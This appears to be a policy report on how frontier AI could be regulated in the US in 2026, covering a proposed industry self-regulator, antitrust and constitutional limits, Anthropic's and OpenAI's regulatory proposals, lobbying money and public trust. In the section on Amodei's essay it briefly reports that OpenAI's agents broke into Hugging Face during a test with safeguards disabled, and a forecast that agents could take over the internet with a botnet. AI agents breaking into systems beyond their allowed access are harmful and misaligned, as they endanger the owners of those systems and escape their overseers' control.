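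Open models are also hard to fit into FINRA's penalty system. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't recall the copies, so suspending the model would achieve little. Thomas would regulate the American companies that run open models for customers. These companies could use only models from an approved list, tested at public expense, and would have to declare under penalty that they had not weakened the safeguards. Open-model developers would avoid most of the cost but would have no vote. Hassabis would give these developers representatives on the board, which addresses the complaint about participation more directly.

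Congress has not passed any of these proposals, so it is too early to call them entry-barrier capture. If SAFA opens, the warning sign of capture would be a threshold that subjects the founders' competitors to rules that add little to what the founders already do.

### Competition law and the FTC

Without legislation from Congress, the three companies would face less antitrust risk in agreeing on tests than in agreeing to delay releases. FINRA can coordinate thousands of competitors because federal law gives it that role. Thomas wants a similar antitrust exception for AI safety. As a temporary measure, Thomas suggests using the Defense Production Act, under which the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement and protect it from antitrust claims.

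Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that this could be seen as "moat digging", according to the law firm Fladgate's newsletter, *AI Round-Up* (2026).

The Nasdaq case gives Ferguson's doubts some support. Those dealers belonged to a supervised self-regulator, but an antitrust case helped bring them to account, and a broad exemption might have protected them. Without any exemption, however, companies might avoid useful agreements for fear of a lawsuit. A narrow waiver could cover shared tests, incident reports and minimum testing periods, but exclude prices, customers and decisions about which rivals may enter the market. Requiring a public authority to approve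 each agreement in advance would make abuse easier to spot. SAFA would reportedly have no such authority above it.

### Constitutional limits on private regulators

The US Constitution restricts how much government power Congress can give to a private organisation. Courts have allowed private bodies to help regulate an industry if public officials keep the final say. A private body needs more supervision the more it can force companies to do.

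FINRA faced this problem when a brokerage called Alpine Securities sued it. In 2024 a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision on its merits. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, the Washington Examiner reports. An AI regulator that could keep a company's main product off the market would need similar review before its harshest penalties took effect.

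Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because its officials exercise real executive power without taking office by the route the Constitution sets out, usually nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which made the same argument in a brief supporting a court challenge to this arrangement. If the courts accepted the argument, an AI regulator with FINRA's powers would probably be unconstitutional too.

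Thomas and Morgan disagree about whether a private board's independence from the president is a strength. The president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas sees the board as the best protection against sudden political changes. Morgan objects to private officials exercising public power because they are outside the president's control. The dispute over childhood vaccines shows why Thomas wants some distance from politicians. But his design would still let a federal agency veto the board's rules and candidates, so the protection would be only partial.

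According to the Cato Institute essay, close supervision makes a private regulator easier to defend in court, but it also brings the approvals and appeals that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. The essay proposes different procedures for different decisions. Experts could update a test within days, while an order to block a model would need prompt review by a federal agency. If SAFA stayed voluntary, it would avoid most of these legal problems because it would not be using government power, but it could not stop a company that refused to cooperate.

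### Publicly approved verifiers

A government can use private expertise without letting companies govern the regulator. It can set the standards itself, or appoint a commission to do so, and license private organisations to check whether companies meet them. For example, California's SB 813, in the form Thomas described in April, would create a state commission to license "independent verification organizations". An AI company that passed a verifier's checks would gain some protection from lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol in a public register and giving people a way to report auditors' misconduct.

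SB 813 differs from SAFA mainly in who approves the auditors. SAFA's founders would run the body that certified the auditors of their own models, whereas under SB 813 a public commission could withdraw the licence of a verifier that was too lenient. Companies would still choose and pay their verifier, as in Hadfield and Clark's plan for competing private regulators, so the commission would have to repeat some of the checks.

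Thomas has two criticisms of the bill. Companies would have no direct role in writing the standards, so the commission might lack technical knowledge. Participation would also be voluntary, so a careful company could still lose business to a careless one. The second criticism is stronger. A commission can get technical knowledge by consulting companies or demanding information from them, without giving them a vote. But legal protection may not persuade a company to participate if it expects to profit more from releasing its model early.

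The liability benefit could also make companies less careful. A developer that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to look for dangers that the official tests miss, and a certificate that shields it in court would weaken that reason. The effect would depend on how much protection the law gave and whether a company that hid what it knew would lose it.

The Cato Institute essay proposes dividing the work among several private bodies, each under an existing federal agency. One for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would decide which models were covered and set a minimum standard. Specialists might notice dangers that a general regulator would miss, and competition could improve their methods. But the essay acknowledges that if companies could choose between bodies, they might pick the most lenient.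 A single model can also be dangerous in several ways, so its developer might have to satisfy all the bodies before release.

Ramzanali and Lenhart would rather have Congress create a public agency with its own experts and with power over competition and data protection as well as AI safety. Thomas accepts that Congress could, in theory, give such an agency everything he wants for a private regulator, including industry funding and high salaries. He doubts it ever would, because Congress does not normally let civil servants earn $1 million a year. But Congress has not shown that it would create his private regulator either.

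Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits or tests before release, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States*. Illinois, however, will require annual independent audits from 2028. If SAFA is certifying auditors by then, Illinois may have to decide whether to accept auditors certified by a body that the audited companies founded.

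## What AI companies and their lobby groups say about regulation

In the autumn of 2026, some of the companies that a frontier AI regulator would oversee asked for stricter rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September calling for slower AI development, and a sequel on 30 November outlining legislation. Within hours of the sequel, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public that month, and OpenAI was preparing to do the same. Critics accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, but several of them had money or political influence at stake too.

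### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had begun helping to build its successors, and this had made progress much faster since about the summer. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

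Several organisations have documented the break-in, but the forecast is Amodei's own. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he does not explain how he arrived at it, and that OpenAI had deliberately disabled its usual safeguards for the test. Readers therefore have to take the forecast largely on trust, although Amodei's company has an interest in the policy that the forecast supports.

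Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so the evaluators could check whether the company kept its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law prevented this. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and asked governments to require its competitors to do the same.

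*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, and again before release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The remaining principles cover embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build the next one, and a power to stop models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities.

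The waiting period is the most original of these ideas. If each model helps to build a better one, each round of improvement may take less time than the last. A 60-day wait before using a new model to help build the next would limit the chain to about six models a year, and a 90-day wait would limit it to four. Companies could still use the new model for safety work during the wait.

Anthropic has begun to apply weaker versions of some of the principles to itself.

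| Proposed legal duty | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at every frontier company | Has started working with embedded evaluators |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | Trial wait of 14 days |
| Regulator can stop a model whose safeguards are inadequate | Delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, by its own decision |

Amodei wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long as Anthropic's 14 days, and Diario TI reports that he admits Anthropic's wait is much shorter. He also describes the company's measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them without breaking a promise.

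### What Anthropic would gain or lose

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slowdown. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would keep its lead. The company had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was promoting a potential $30 trillion market before its share sale. Karpf is willing to assume Amodei's concern is genuine, but does not think the industry should police itself.

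Amodei's position on China also suits Anthropic. He wants to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies and limit their remote access to foreign data centres. There are security reasons for these restrictions, but they would also hold back Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic on price.

Other proposals would disadvantage Anthropic. A waiting period would hurt a company most if AI does much of its research, and Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development work. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable in court for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with a safety law. A company that wanted a law mainly for its own protection would have asked for immunity instead. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's passage on liability and agrees with it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

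Anthropic has already accepted a competitive disadvantage by delaying the start of training for its next model from November to January 2027. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". Amodei puts the usual gap between American developers at a few months, so against a rival three months behind, Anthropic would give up about half its lead. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work, and that more than 100 others will follow.

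The delay's effect on sales is less clear. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while Mynavi News and Diario TI describe a delay in training. A company can delay training and still sell the models it has already built, and Anthropic had released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November.

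Investors did not seem to think the plan would harm Anthropic much. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* cites a CNBC report that the company's shares rose about 9% on the day of the essay. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*, also citing CNBC, gives a rise of 5%, perhaps from a different time of day. Either figure is weak evidence, because the shares had been trading for little more than a week and were already volatile.

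Although the essay was about caution, it also worked as an advertisement. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own for security reasons, and that Claude had made this faster. Mynavi News reports that shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day. The essay had persuaded some investors that Anthropic's product could replace those of other companies.

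### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

In OpenAI's memo *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman are less specific about law. They want limits on how far AI may surpass people, and companies could relax the limits as safety methods improve. Developers would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

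The thresholds would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words), the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right token a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2.

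This measure is easier to check than a promise to be careful, but it has serious weaknesses. Models divide text into tokens differently, and a score depends on which text the company chooses. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that OpenAI's published figures come from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. It also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step before it answers.

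Altman and Brockman propose no way to enforce the limits and give the government no particular role. This is the clearest difference from Amodei's plan. It suits OpenAI, which would help write the standards and would not face a regulator that could block its models. Common standards would also stop less careful competitors from overtaking OpenAI. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the founders give this as a reason for common standards.

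OpenAI has accepted some competitive disadvantages. It publishes its perplexity scores, which show competitors how fast it is improving, and in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what the memo calls a "real competitive cost". But Webtekno points out that the pause followed a series of security failures, whereas Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. A pause after such failures is weaker evidence of restraint, because the company may have little choice.

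In September Altman had been more open to government. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements and said companies should not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting. The two positions are compatible, but a company can welcome a federal law in general without accepting any particular duty.

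### The capture charge and the critics' interests

Amodei's critics argue that he wants rules that his company can afford but its challengers cannot. In October 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering. He later dismissed the November plan as a set of fixed costs for big laboratories to absorb. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in technology startups, and rules that burdened startups could reduce the value of such investments. He also served an administration that had promised to deregulate AI.

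Yann LeCun made a similar charge in November 2025, when he was about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI scientist. Anthropic had just reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with little human help. According to tportal's *Amodei proziva Big Tech, LeCun optužuje za manipulaciju*, LeCun told a worried US senator that people seeking regulatory capture were exploiting his fears to restrict open models. Meta had built much of its AI strategy on giving models away, so such restrictions would have hurt LeCun's employer.

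Il Foglio describes the demand for embedded evaluators as "raising rivals' costs", in which a company adopts an expensive practice and then asks the state to impose it on everyone else. The newspaper compares this to "Bootleggers and Baptists", the economist Bruce Yandle's name for an alliance in which moral campaigners and people who profit from a ban support the same law. Baptists wanted to stop Sunday alcohol sales for religious reasons, and bootleggers welcomed the ban because it removed their legal competitors for the day. Il Foglio sees Amodei as both a moral campaigner and someone who would profit from the law.

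This argument applies more to small outsiders than to Anthropic's main competitors. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft can pay for evaluators as easily as Anthropic can, so the rule would give it no lasting cost advantage over them. Altman, Elon Musk and the head of Google DeepMind quickly endorsed the September essay. They may share Amodei's fears, or they may expect large companies to gain together from rules that are hard for newcomers to meet.

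Trump disagreed, calling fear of AI a "hoax" and asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. The newspaper replies with Stigler's theory of regulation, which explains why a company might ask for rules but can't show whether these rules would be bad for the public.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who publicly opposed the White House plan for an AI self-regulator, has long criticized Amodei. In June 2025 he accused Amodei of believing that AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, which Amodei denied. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train their models, so slower training could reduce its orders. It also loses sales because of the export controls that Amodei supports. Diario TI reports that Nvidia suspended shipments to Southeast Asia because of new American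 rules on remote access to chips.

Since both sides have interests at stake, the best way to judge the charge is by what is in the proposals.

### Would small developers be exempt?

Diario TI reports that Amodei's law would apply to frontier companies and not to smaller ones. He did not set a dividing line in November, but Anthropic had suggested one in June in a policy framework that accompanied an essay by Amodei (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that the rules would cover only developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

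A startup with $200 million in revenue and $300 million in research spending would be exempt, however powerful its model. The proposal is better on this point than its critics suggest, since most of the businesses that Sacks says he wants to protect, with their small custom models, would fall far below the threshold.

The charge is stronger for companies that grow past the revenue threshold. The same compliance costs would take a hundred times as large a share of revenue from a company that had just reached $500 million as from one with $50 billion, so the burden would be heaviest just as a company was becoming a serious competitor. A law could reduce this problem by phasing in the duties as revenue grows.

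The exemption would also cover a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model. Anthropic proposed reviewing the criteria every year and eventually replacing the compute threshold with one based on what a model can do, as Thomas did in his plan for a self-regulator.

Evaluation may be the most expensive duty. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A newcomer could not pay that, but the barrier to entry would be far lower if the law required something much cheaper, such as one small team of evaluators.

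The article also raises doubts about the evaluators' independence. METR takes no money from AI companies, but according to the article it has received funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. That connection is indirect, but the Accenture contract is a more direct conflict of interest because Anthropic pays the firm that evaluates it.

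Independent evaluators may be needed to check compliance with Amodei's speed limit, which The New Indian Express compares with arms control. Satellites could count the missiles that a treaty limited, but a data centre training a new model looks from outside like one answering customers' questions. Only someone inside the company could check whether it had respected a waiting period. Embedded evaluators therefore have a purpose that the theory of raising rivals' costs does not explain.

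### Anthropic's draft bill

A company's private proposals to lawmakers can reveal more about its views on regulation than its essays do. In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress became public. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. He thought it was stronger than an existing bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill.

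Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety campaigners were furious about Anthropic's leaked bill and that the company said it would revise it. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wanted regulators to be able to block dangerous models.

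Amodei may have changed his mind, either on his own or because of the campaigners. But he had already opposed a ban on state AI laws in 2025, so the November position was not new, and the draft may have been a concession to Republicans whose votes it needed. Democrats then won control of the next Congress in early November, which made such a concession less necessary. The next version of the bill will be better evidence than the essay. According to Diario TI, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight whatever it recommends in its essays.

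The bill also led to an unusually direct argument about whether Anthropic's actions match its message. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode listed actions that he thought contradicted it, including $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research and the removal of its pledge to pause. Amodei responded by listing sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying the Mythos model, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies and giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that these were expensive, but suspects that Anthropic had little choice in several cases.

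Federal pre-emption could weaken some existing duties. In its June framework, Anthropic proposed that companies report serious security incidents within 15 days, while New York's law allows 72 hours. If Congress adopted the 15-day period and overrode state laws, companies would have five times as long to report.

### Two California bills and the trade associations

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to adopt safety plans and be able to shut the models down. It would also have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill in 2024, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic first asked lawmakers to narrow the state's power to act before harm occurred. After they amended the bill, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but did not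 formally endorse it. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

Anthropic's 2024 position is hard to reconcile with Amodei's 2026 demand that regulators be able to stop a model before it is trained. Amodei says the risks have become clearer. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws until June 2026, and that Amodei cited the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview as a reason to go further. His explanation is plausible, but it also means that the company supported strong powers only when no bill containing them was close to becoming law.

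SB 53, a transparency law passed in 2025, did not include the earlier bill's shutdown requirement. Anthropic endorsed it. Two trade associations, Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, lobbied against it. Google and Amazon help to fund Chamber of Progress, and both had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Publishing these frameworks is much of what SB 53 requires, so the association was lobbying against making two of its funders' voluntary commitments compulsory.

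A company can have honest reasons for this. It may think 50 different state laws would be harder to follow than one voluntary standard, or it may disagree with its association on a particular bill. But an association also lets companies oppose a rule without doing so in their own names. Google and Amazon are also large investors in Anthropic, so their money supported both an opponent of the bill and its best-known supporter in the industry.

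At almost no cost, each company could publish its position on every major AI bill next to the positions of the associations it pays, and explain any differences. Readers could then better judge the companies' statements.

### Money in the 2026 elections

The best-funded opponent of strict AI rules in the 2026 congressional elections was probably Leading the Future, a super PAC, meaning a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) gave these figures on 21 October, shortly before the vote:

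| Donor | Given to Leading the Future | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | He is president of OpenAI |
| Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders | $50 million | Venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI |

The group was spending millions to influence at least 48 House and Senate races. It opposes regulation that would "unduly constrain or delay" American AI development, and says it wants a strong and responsible national framework. One candidate it backed, Andy Barr of Kentucky, supports a federal law that would stop states from enforcing their own AI rules.

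Five weeks after the Reuters report, Brockman signed the memo calling for limits on superintelligence. He could argue that "unduly" leaves room for sensible limits, and he wrote in 2025 that being pro-AI does not mean being against regulation. OpenAI says the donation was personal. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to oppose Leading the Future, accuses some industry leaders of paying "lip service to regulation" because they know what the public wants.

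The money Brockman gave is better evidence than the memo of what he wanted Congress to do when he gave it. His views may have changed since. The New York Times reported in September that the Brockmans had withdrawn from a pledge to give another $25 million, and Leading the Future declined to comment. If the report is right, the group lost half of what it could have expected from them.

On the other side, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation is more consistent with the company's public statements than Brockman's is with his. Even so, people from the AI industry have helped pay for both campaigns about AI regulation.

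The amount a company spends on lobbying doesn't by itself show whether it wants more regulation or less. Il Foglio notes that companies and other groups reported spending $5.3 billion on federal lobbying in 2025, and concludes that they cannot be spending so much to get fewer rules. That doesn't follow, because they may be paying lobbyists to weaken or delay a rule, or to win a subsidy.

### How companies influence AI policy

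Companies also influence policy in ways other than public essays and campaign donations. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in early 2024. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, 10 mentioned influence over academic research, and 9 mentioned control of information. Seven mentioned companies' high status among officials, and 7 mentioned influence through the media.

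These numbers show how many experts raised each subject, not how much effect it had. Experts may mention a visible channel, such as lobbying, more often than a less visible one. The interviews also took place before Congress and the states had considered most of the laws that companies now try to influence.

Later events fit the experts' account of agenda-setting. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators on 12 September, and 17 days later six companies signed the White House Accord, which promised outside auditors or evaluators. Amodei writes that the Accord recommended steps similar to his. The timing doesn't prove that he caused the Accord, since many others had called for outside checks for years. But he had helped to make the debate about how fast companies should build frontier AI and who should check them, rather than, for example, who should own it or whether to build it at all.

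Companies' control of information still matters because evaluators depend on them for evidence. METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress in AI capabilities had nearly doubled in a year, mostly because the company used its own AI, according to a TechCrunch report summarised by Diario TI. The finding supports Amodei's case for a speed limit, but outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic withheld much of the supporting evidence from the public for commercial reasons.

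Amodei accepts that self-regulation isn't enough, since a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that companies should still set voluntary standards together while lawmakers catch up.

### Whom does the public trust?

In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 59% of US adults had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively.

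One question was about companies' own conduct and the other about the government's competence as a regulator, so these figures don't show that people trust companies more. Someone may doubt that Congress will write a good law and still prefer its law to one that companies write for themselves.

People in other countries trust some public authorities more than others to regulate AI. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries, and in the median country 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. The EU had already passed a general AI law, which may have increased trust in it, but opinions of the three powers on other matters probably also affected the answers.

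Both surveys predate the Hugging Face break-in, the autumn essays and the White House Accord, so opinions may have changed. They also measure trust in institutions, not belief in particular messages. To measure how the source of a message affects belief in it, researchers would have to show people the same warning about AI and attribute it at random to a developer, a health or safety agency, or a university. The Australian alcohol experiment could not separate the effect of source from that of content, because the industry's advertisements differed from the public ones in both.
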